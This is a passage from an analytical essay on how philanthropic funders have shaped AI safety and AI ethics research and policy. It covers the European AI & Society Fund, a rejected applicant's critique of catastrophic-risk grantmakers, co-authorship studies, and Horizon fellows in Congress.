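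The policy claims call for caution for different reasons. The fund credited close collaboration among grantees with "tangible victories" when the European Parliament adopted civil society positions on issues such as facial recognition and predictive policing. The grantees wrote their reports shortly before Parliament voted, but the fund published its summary six months later, when it knew the result. The vote settled only Parliament's negotiating position, not the final law.

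Some grantee reports were less flattering, and probably more reliable for that reason. Friends of the Earth Europe found it hard to collaborate with the other grantees because its work on farming was so different from theirs. Grantees also said they still struggled to follow many pieces of legislation at once while facing well-funded industry lobbying.

By 2025 the European AI & Society Fund was supporting 60 organisations and 14 fellows, and more than half of the organisations worked on social and environmental justice, according to its *Annual report 2025*. If most of the organisations were new to AI, the fund would have drawn many groups into the field, but the total does not separate newcomers from groups that had worked on AI for years. The achievements listed in the report's summary are mostly activities, such as court cases, toolkits for policymakers and research on the market power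 of large technology companies.

In *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the European AI & Society Fund also reported record demand for its €5,000 grants for learning, development and wellbeing, with requests from 29 grantees. The fund took this as a sign of the difficult conditions its grantees work in. One in five requests, or about six, concerned individual wellbeing at work. Activists may well be exhausted, but the other requests could simply mean that staff wanted training and knew the grants were available.

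### Asking the field what it needs

Before most of its grants had produced results, the European AI Fund commissioned a three-part study of what the field needed. *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, which the fund published in 2021 under its earlier name, draws on that study. One researcher reviewed policy documents and other written sources. In June 2021, another interviewed 11 academics and members of civil society groups, both grantees and non-grantees. The third part drew on interviews with foundations in Europe and North America.

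The 11 interviewees discussed ten kinds of expertise that civil society needs. They most often prioritised investigations and strategic litigation (bringing court cases chosen for their wider effects). Some doubted that court cases changed much in practice, even when they started a public debate. Interviewees mentioned policy expertise least often, but the interviewer had not specifically asked about it because building it was already central to the fund's strategy. The ranking is therefore little evidence of whether the fund was right to emphasise policy.

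One interviewee said that "the fund should keep doing what it is doing". The interviews were anonymous, which probably helped people speak freely, but it also means readers cannot tell whether the fund was paying this interviewee's salary.

Interviewees also criticised funders in general. They saw a lot of duplicated work on AI and wanted donors to coordinate. They also wanted donors to state clearly what they would fund, so that groups did not waste time on hopeless applications. One had mixed feelings about how much of their organisation's time digital rights groups were taking up. Funders can easily miss this kind of redirection. A migrant rights group that spends a day a week explaining deportation databases to technology campaigners has a day less for migrants, even if nobody has asked it to change its mission.

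The interviews with foundations were also meant to find new members for the fund. The fund repeated the exercise for the 2023 review, interviewing 11 European foundations that were not yet partners and a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation.

Few of the European foundations named AI in their strategies, and most described their focus as democracy. The European AI & Society Fund concluded that a foundation usually enters the field because a trustee or staff member sees how AI affects its existing work and champions the subject. One programme manager with a background in computer science was pushing colleagues to take technology seriously. Another wanted to fund work on disinformation aimed at young immigrants, but did not expect to persuade the foundation's leaders. At a third foundation, a trustee had found money for two conferences, but the staff thought the subject too technical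 to take further.

Champions are a believable explanation, partly because the details are ordinary. But the fund heard mostly from staff who had agreed to talk about AI, and many of the foundations it approached never replied. The study is therefore unlikely to include foundations where nobody cares about AI or where a champion gave up years ago.

When asked what a pooled fund could offer them, interviewees always mentioned information and exchange. They liked the idea of learning from the fund's staff and reaching countries they did not know well, but many hesitated even to ask their trustees about joining. The fund hoped for their money, and praising its lunch seminars let them politely avoid offering any. It had 17 partners in 2025, only three more than in 2023.

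Foundation staff also predicted their own field poorly. After its 2021 interviews, the fund expected American foundations to put more money into work on bias in AI. Two years later, the MacArthur manager said this trend was already receding and hardly any new funders had appeared since 2020. This fits the view that little of the $200 million announced by MacArthur and nine other foundations five months later was new money.

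### A rejected applicant counts the grantmakers

Grantees who hope for renewal rarely criticize their funders in public, but an applicant with no funding left to lose may. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits of advanced AI, published a long critique of five catastrophic-risk funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

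The director had an obvious stake in the subject. The first four funders had recently turned the group down, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it in the past. In May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. It had stopped operating by the time the last part of the critique appeared. The director also urged private donors to consider making their own evaluations instead of relying on the large funders.

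The main charge was that these funders preferred research to advocacy because most of their staff were researchers. To test this, the director read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who evaluated AI grants. Someone with several years of work in politics or government, including some direct persuasion, counted as one advocacy expert. Borderline cases counted as half an expert, and people with about a year's experience as 0.15. The director found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience:

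1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

On the other side were 15 people with mainly research backgrounds. The director added half a researcher for each of the five borderline cases, and for three of the ten people with minor political experience:

15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That gives almost four researchers for every advocacy expert. The ratio depends heavily on five borderline cases, which included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. It would fall to about 2 to 1 if all five counted only as advocates, and rise to nearly 9 to 1 if they counted only as researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way.

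The count may still be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. It left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, and it gave a junior employee at a small fund the same weight as a senior one at Open Philanthropy. The research category was also broad and included some recent graduates.

The imbalance's effect on grants is harder to show. The director estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. But a funder that had already decided research was more useful would also hire researchers to assess it. Tax law is another possible explanation. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. Open Philanthropy said in its rejection letter that this made money for such groups scarce. It also expressed doubts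 about the center's political skills and lobbying record.

The director also looked for people on the AI teams who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement from which most of these funders draw their staff, and found essentially none. The closest matches were a professional fundraiser and a few people who had worked at ordinary charities. Longview employed someone who had spent a decade making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, but that person did not work on AI.

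Coefficient's staff, by contrast, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, that they had more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They said they had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, followed the results, and had access to private information about grantees. The director complained that the staff had never learned how other foundations work. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows which kind of experience leads to better grants.

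### The dispute over written criteria

The director had spent five years helping counties in the western United States score applications for homelessness funding. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The scores were public, so applicants could see why they had lost. The director wanted AI funders to publish similar criteria and their weights, but thought funders should be free to overrule the scores if they explained why.

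Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said that it considered them holistically. Fund managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a single score from −5 to +5 and supported those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Applicants had no way to know how much each consideration counted or how they had done on it.

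All five funders received drafts before publication, and several corrected factual errors. Most of their known responses on criteria come from the director's own account of conversations with individual staff:

- One Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, though several foundations publish detailed scoring guides. The manager also said that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles.
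- Another grantmaker had come to think that cost-effectiveness was too hard to calculate correctly, so that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement.
- A third worried that groups would chase the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

The director answered the third objection by proposing to score the quality of meetings as well as their number. That would help, but someone would still have to judge quality. Points work well for housing because a programme knows within a year or so how many people it has housed. The director accepted that AI governance provides very little feedback of this kind. A lobbying group can do everything right and still see its bill fail because Congress is busy with a budget fight. This lack of feedback weakens the case for both points and intuition. Published weights would make decisions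 easier to understand and challenge, but they might not make them more accurate.

One reader objected in the comments that Open Philanthropy had helped found a policy centre at Georgetown University and regularly consulted people with policy experience. The reader added that its relevant teams had only about ten members, so it could not employ an expert in everything. The director replied that most people at such centres write papers and have never had to win a politician's vote. Another reader agreed that the funders had made serious political mistakes but saw nothing wrong with informal judgements, as long as the people making them understood politics.

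The strongest objection to the director's case came from a former employee of the group, who largely agreed that funders undervalued advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee gave more weight to the group's own mistakes than before. The group had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and two founding members had left early. The director could accurately describe the funders' rejection letters, but had not seen the applications that beat the group's.

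### Grantmakers on their own work

Grantmakers agree with one part of this criticism, that there are too few of them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient said in its recruitment post that it had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. As an employer with vacancies, it has a reason to stress its need for applicants, but it has little to gain from inventing a shortage.

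Applicants notice the shortage mainly through delays. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though a few very slow replies could have raised it. The chair accepted a fair share of the blame and thought a team of part-timers was badly suited to the number of applications.

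One response is to train more grantmakers. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, described work on an AI safety grantmaking course at BlueDot Impact, itself a Coefficient grantee, and was recruiting current grantmakers to help develop the curriculum. These grantmakers know the field best, but if the director was right that they know little about other foundations' methods, their students may not learn those methods either.

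In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance explained the funder's priorities by saying that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument is only a small part of what is needed. That could justify caution about campaigns, but it does less to explain the rejection of the Center for AI Policy, which held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff.

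In an exchange before the director's critique, lukeprog also disputed how much Open Philanthropy depended on one donor. A commenter had estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced and expected that share to hold, which lukeprog said was untrue. Coefficient later reported that Good Ventures' share was roughly 80 percent in 2025. This is only a partial check, because the commenter wanted to exclude gifts that another donor would have made anyway, and no published figure does that.

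The two also disagreed about policy groups on the political right. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some of this work. According to lukeprog, other donors had millions of dollars available for it, and the problem was that years of searching had turned up only a few promising projects. The commenter argued that the funders had partly caused this shortage. Someone who believes that the field's largest donor will not support a conservative AI policy group may never start one, and surveys of grantees and rejected applicants would miss that person.

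## What studies of AI research communities show

Several outside researchers have used papers, forum posts and CVs to work out who studies AI's risks, and with whom. These sources leave out people who never entered the field. None of the researchers started from a list of grants, so their studies describe the fields philanthropists funded much better than they show what the funding changed.

### How the AI safety community grew

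As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept seeing people at AI events who shared an interest in superintelligent machines, and she thought of them as a tight cluster outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a lot of money into their causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed wanted to know how the money would affect a group that was already close-knit and well placed.

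In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four of the AI safety community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They call it an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

One study begins with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a reading group, finds forums about AI's long-term future, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Philanthropy can fund the community that shapes these choices without paying the student directly. Many Future Fund grants went to organisations, research and media projects that enlarged the community and its influence. Without such support, the student might have worked on something else, such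 as bias in hiring software.

Some of the money reached established scientists directly. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that the Future Fund had sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do this research, and that they saw the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". The grants redirected these professors' work for at least a semester, but Ahmed did not say how many professors took the money or what they worked on afterwards.

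Prizes can attract outsiders too. In late 2022 a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised sponsorship from the Future Fund and $100,000 in best-paper awards. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru wrote in her Wired essay *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety* that she knew of no academic discipline that offered such sums.

### Signs of uniform thinking

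Ahmed and colleagues see a risk in how closely the community combines recruitment with research. A student can be recruited through a forum, publish a first paper there and have it judged by the forum's readers. Ahmed also told Hendrix that forum users sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Leaving out those links makes it harder for outsiders to see how many contributors come from the same community.

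The study looked closely at only one community, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more insular than other young fields. AI safety's critics also form a small circle. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had earlier objected that some of the papers were too negative about computer scientists.

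Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but they also describe bitter disagreements within it. Although people in this community tend to share a vocabulary and a sense of what is at stake, they don't agree on what to do. Some think that OpenAI and Anthropic make AI safer, and others think these companies are the main cause of the danger. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI still divides them. Critics say it sped up a dangerous race, while defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

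Researchers who share assumptions can still accept weak results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The study was a small pilot coded by one person, with no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers.

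### What has changed since the FTX money

The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve within a year, but it grew. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a Montreal professor recalled that most academics had until recently dismissed the field as "very fringe". A Harvard researcher now called it a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a mentored training programme for newcomers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

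The community that Ahmed and colleagues described is therefore now only part of a larger field. A student can find safety research in an ordinary computer science department without visiting the forums. But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that many non-profit researchers still saw little reason to publish at academic conferences. One reason they gave was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

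Funding may also have made mechanistic interpretability fashionable. This field tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Two academics wrote in a 2024 paper, partly in jest, that students need advisers and funders need grant recipients. They had seen the demand for advisers push some language researchers towards the topic. If these accounts are right, funders, companies and students all encouraged the work, and it would be hard to say how much the funders added.

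### Counting who writes with whom

AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety, studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

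Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. The researchers then classified authors the same way and built a network linking coauthors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed on one side of the divide. The rate was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the three fit together if the calculation ignores every tie to a mixed author. For each tie between the two sides, a 73.5 percent rate implies about 2.77 ties within safety, and a 68.2 percent rate implies about 2.14 within ethics:

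(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

The headline figure therefore seems to describe only specialists, although 51 percent of the people in the network were labelled mixed. That label may overstate how many people work on both sides, because a single ethics keyword is enough to give it to a safety researcher. Specialists do co-author within their own side more than chance would predict. If they had chosen co-authors at random, only about half of their ties would have been within one side.

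Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the two fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sat on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, a pattern common in science. Removing the top 100 authors eliminated the top 1 percent's role in both the real and the shuffled networks.

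The gap looks smaller on a simpler measure. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random.

All these figures depend on how one separates AI safety from AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety. Most AI ethics work would then count as AI safety, and there would be no divide to measure. Conference papers also leave out much of the work that safety researchers post on forums, so the real gap could be wider than the study found.

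### Funding lines or disciplines?

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide on separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments. They collected no data on funding or departments, so they cannot say which matters most.

Separate conferences look less important in a newer study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 97 percent of the safety papers and 66 percent of the ethics papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences. Many researchers from the two fields evidently publish at the same conferences without writing papers together.

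Safety and ethics researchers use different methods. Silva and Oduro found that 38 percent of safety papers analysed the inside of a model, compared with 2 percent of ethics papers, while about 10 percent of ethics papers studied people, compared with 1 percent of safety papers. Researchers who interview benefit claimants have few reasons to write papers with those who trace signals through a neural network, whoever funds them. Disciplinary differences cannot fully explain the separation between the two groups, though, because 69 percent of ethics papers also relied on automated measurements, the usual evidence in computer science.

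The intellectual split between AI safety and AI ethics also predates most of the funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff, about a decade before Open Philanthropy began funding the subject. AI ethics drew on different sources, including critical theory and the social study of technology. Funders probably did not create the divide, but they may have widened it by supporting each side separately.

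Funding acknowledgements in papers could help to test whether funding shapes collaboration more than discipline does. Researchers could compare computer scientists who use the same methods but have different funders with those who share a funder but use different methods. If the first group rarely write together and the second often do, funding probably matters more.

### What grew, and when

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of all papers the ten conferences accepted. They counted 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers reached 6.4 percent of the total and narrowly overtook ethics papers.

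The timing of the growth in safety papers fits a response to new AI systems better than a direct response to grants. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023, when safety was still only 1.5 percent of papers. The share jumped a year later, after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Grants may still have helped by funding the training of people who were then ready to supervise newcomers. The definition of safety also tends to capture more papers in later years, because it covers highly capable systems, and few of those existed to test in 2020.

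Critics of the catastrophic-risk funders often make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that a focus on speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. The paper counts give this limited support. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same six years, so the field grew quickly and kept roughly its share of a fast-growing total. But at the mainstream conferences alone, its share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. The counts also cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been if the safety field had stayed small.

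Interpretability, red-teaming (attempts to make models misbehave) and alignment training made up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These are some of the catastrophic-risk funders' most distinctive concerns, so if the funders were trying to get academic conferences to focus on these topics, they had little success. They may have had more success elsewhere, since non-profits and companies publish much of this work in reports and on forums.

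Silva and Oduro had a second model recode samples of the papers. The two models mostly agreed on which papers belonged in the two fields, but agreed less on whether safety or ethics was really a paper's purpose. Such errors are too small to explain the overall trend, but they could explain safety's narrow lead over ethics in 2025.

### Company money in universities

Large technology companies, like philanthropists, could shape these fields. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares them with the tobacco industry, which spent heavily on academic research after scientists linked smoking to cancer. The tobacco companies' research council paid for a lot of good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. This is a clear case of agenda setting, since even honest scientists could help the industry by working on other topics.

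Abdalla and Abdalla studied how widely technology companies fund tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched websites and CVs for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded graduate fellowships and past work for the companies, including internships and consulting.

They found that 125 of the 148 faculty with known funding sources (84 percent) had received money from one of these companies at some stage of their careers. Another 119 had not published enough information to classify. The true share would be 47 percent if none of those 119 had ever taken company money, and 91 percent if all of them had. Among faculty with known sources, 52 percent had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies.

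Of the 33 faculty with known funding sources who had written on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to the companies. Among the ethics authors, 58 percent had received direct grants or awards, the same share as among AI faculty in general. The companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers broadly, including some who also wrote about ethics, rather than singling out their critics.

The study measured exposure to company money, not its effects. An internship at Google in 2008 counts towards the 84 percent, even if the professor has since criticised Google. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence research, and they did not compare the work of funded and unfunded faculty. Their data stop in 2020, before the boom in language models.

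The figures mainly show how common outside money already was at elite universities. A philanthropic grant to a computer scientist there usually competes with company funding, which some foundations see as a reason to give. A matching count of philanthropic grants would make the comparison much more useful, because a professor with money from both sources may depend less on either.

### Did the funders build a field around their own worldview?

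Gebru and Torres (2024) make the most sweeping version of this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that expect technology to transform or even replace humanity. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that the same racism, ableism and other prejudices remain common among its builders, who talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They think researchers should build systems for defined tasks that people can test properly.

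Gebru had linked the argument to philanthropy in the Wired essay, writing that "Research priorities follow the funding". Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that the movement's money was drawing scientists and policy specialists into one ideology and obscuring the alternatives.

Campos and Schiff, who are much less hostile, agree on some of the history. They describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. They also write that Open Philanthropy's large, steady funding let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

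However, an idea's origins are weak evidence about the people who use it now. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, accepts that many employees of AI companies reject its vision or have never heard of it. A test for deception in language models can also be useful regardless of its inventor's views on colonising space. The criticism is stronger when it concerns which harms the field leaves out.

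Silva and Oduro make this narrower argument, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They argue that AI safety repeats this when it counts a rogue AI as a catastrophe but discrimination against Black people as mere bias. They found that most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm, with Nvidia and Cohere among the exceptions.

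None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, but Silva and Oduro had told the classifier to put most work on social bias under ethics, so the safety group was bound to contain few papers about race. They acknowledge this, and also checked the language of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language treated speakers of African American English unfairly. These filters are safety measures, so it is reasonable to ask why research on their failures is assigned to another field.

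Defenders of the funders reply that the funders supported work almost nobody else would take on. Campos and Schiff note that the community existed before universities had courses or credentials in the subject, so donors had to back people without the usual signs of expertise. Federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. lukeprog of Open Philanthropy counts a network of government safety institutes and the companies' own safety policies among the results of the field's behind-the-scenes work.

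Some of this agreement comes from people with ties to the funders, including the leaders of OpenAI, which had taken their money. Geoffrey Hinton's agreement is harder to attribute to funding, because he had a long and celebrated career in AI before leaving Google over AI's risks. His change of mind suggests that people who did not need a grant could also be persuaded. Silva and Oduro, however, cite him as an example of the problem, because he told an interviewer that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

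The reply works well against the claim that donors invented a concern that no serious scientist would hold. It is less effective against Silva and Oduro, because early funders can frame a question too narrowly even when it is neglected and important. The case for special support has also weakened now that safety papers outnumber ethics papers at major conferences, although very few of the safety papers deal with the most extreme risks.

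The critics also have funders. Humanity AI's first grantees include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and Data & Society, where Oduro works. Gebru was making this case years before Humanity AI existed, so the coalition funded an existing critic. Many safety researchers could also say that they held their views before they received their grants.

### Testing whether grants change research

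The best test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Researchers would classify each applicant's papers from the three years before the decision and the three years after, without knowing who won.

Suppose safety papers rise from 10 to 40 percent of grant winners' work and from 10 to 25 percent of rejected applicants' work. About half of the winners' 30-point increase would then have happened without the grants. If both groups had instead started at 70 percent, the funder would mostly have been selecting people who already worked on safety.

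The coders would also need to record each paper's assumptions, such as whether AI will soon surpass people, and the harms it mentions, because topics alone would not settle the dispute about worldviews. If funded scientists came to share more of these assumptions than rejected applicants did, that would be good evidence for the critics' charge. If they changed topic but still disagreed about the assumptions, the funders would look more like supporters of a neglected question.

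Coefficient Giving could make it possible to compare funded and rejected applicants, since it has a long record of AI grants and knows whom it turned down. But some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, often from the same few donors, so the comparison would understate the grants' effect. Grants can also change a whole field by paying for workshops and training that rejected applicants attend too.

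The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 may offer another test. Some researchers had probably already received their money, while others never received grants that had been approved, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. ChatGPT was released the same month, but it would have affected both groups, so it could not easily explain a lasting difference between them.

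## What case studies of policy and journalism show

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen people who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Two months later, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation Open Philanthropy had also funded, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Both stories concern decisions with dates, documents and named participants, so outsiders can check some of the links between the money and the policy.

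### Process tracing

Political scientists call this method process tracing. A researcher divides a decision into steps, lists the rival explanations for it, and works out what each one predicts at every step. Evidence helps only where the predictions differ. If a think tank and a senator both want a new AI agency, a record that they met is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because people who already agree often meet.

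Timing can rule out an explanation. For example, a grant made in May cannot explain a bill introduced that March. Researchers call this check a hoop test because an explanation must pass it to remain possible. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which an official pastes a grantee's paragraph into a draft law. The explanation may still be true if nobody finds such an email, since much persuasion happens by phone.

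The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a think tank's memo shaped a clause. The clause has the same goal as the memo, which would happen 90 percent of the time if the memo shaped it and 60 percent of the time if it did not, because many experts share the goal. The odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent:

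1 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1.5

The researcher then notices that the clause repeats an odd technical error from the memo. That might happen 10 percent of the time if officials worked from the memo and 0.5 percent of the time otherwise:

1.5 × (0.10 / 0.005) = 30

Odds of 30 to 1 mean a probability of about 97 percent. Figures this exact are rare in real cases, but one unusual detail can be stronger evidence than a long list of shared opinions. Even then, the researcher would have to find out whether a grant paid for the memo and whether the think tank would have written it anyway.

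### Horizon's fellows in Washington

The people in Politico's first story were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. A placement goes ahead only if both the fellow and the host want it.

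*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's finding that the three senators leading AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each hosted a fellow. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had recently unveiled plans to license AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

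Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later raised a similar concern, saying that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

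Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper, which was critical of the programme, counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

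Given these answers, Horizon probably does not secretly test applicants' beliefs, but applicants also select themselves. The programme began inside Open Philanthropy, so it will be better known among people who already share that organisation's concerns. Horizon could measure this by surveying applicants anonymously about AI risk before choosing fellows, then surveying the fellows again two years later.

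The fellows' documented work is more varied than the first reports implied. One fellow helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme, and others studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, and how to audit AI tools for equity. Two fellows worked on limiting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that many of Open Philanthropy's allies favour. According to Horizon's profiles, one was "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the agency that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

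National security hawks also want those controls, which makes it hard to tell whether a Horizon fellow influenced Senator Jim Banks. While hosting the fellow, Banks wrote with Senator Elizabeth Warren about the chip company Nvidia and its dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. If the fellow was behind the bill, there should be evidence in drafts or emails, and Banks's interest in the subject should have grown after the fellow arrived. If Banks was acting on views he already held about China, his office would probably have found someone else to write the bill had the fellow not been there. Banks's office did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions, so the public record goes no further. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

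The timing suggests that fellows did not create the interest in AI in some offices. Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three lead senators, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon's first class. Heinrich's fellow may have changed what his office did about AI, but he was already interested in the subject. Licensing also had a more famous advocate than any fellow in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who proposed it at Blumenthal's hearing in May 2023. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory tests of advanced models as something legislators might consider.

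Horizon's effect on careers is easier to see. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment by a group that advises donors, reported that everyone who completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and the standard salary has risen from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for the class starting in 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Some fellows would have found government jobs without Horizon, but Zwetsloot started the programme because he had seen how hard it was for engineers to get into policy work when he was hiring for a Georgetown think tank.

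### RAND and the Biden executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put the first grant, $5.5 million in April, into a training programme and a fund for research that policymakers need. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes the second grant, $10.5 million in October. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their most powerful models.

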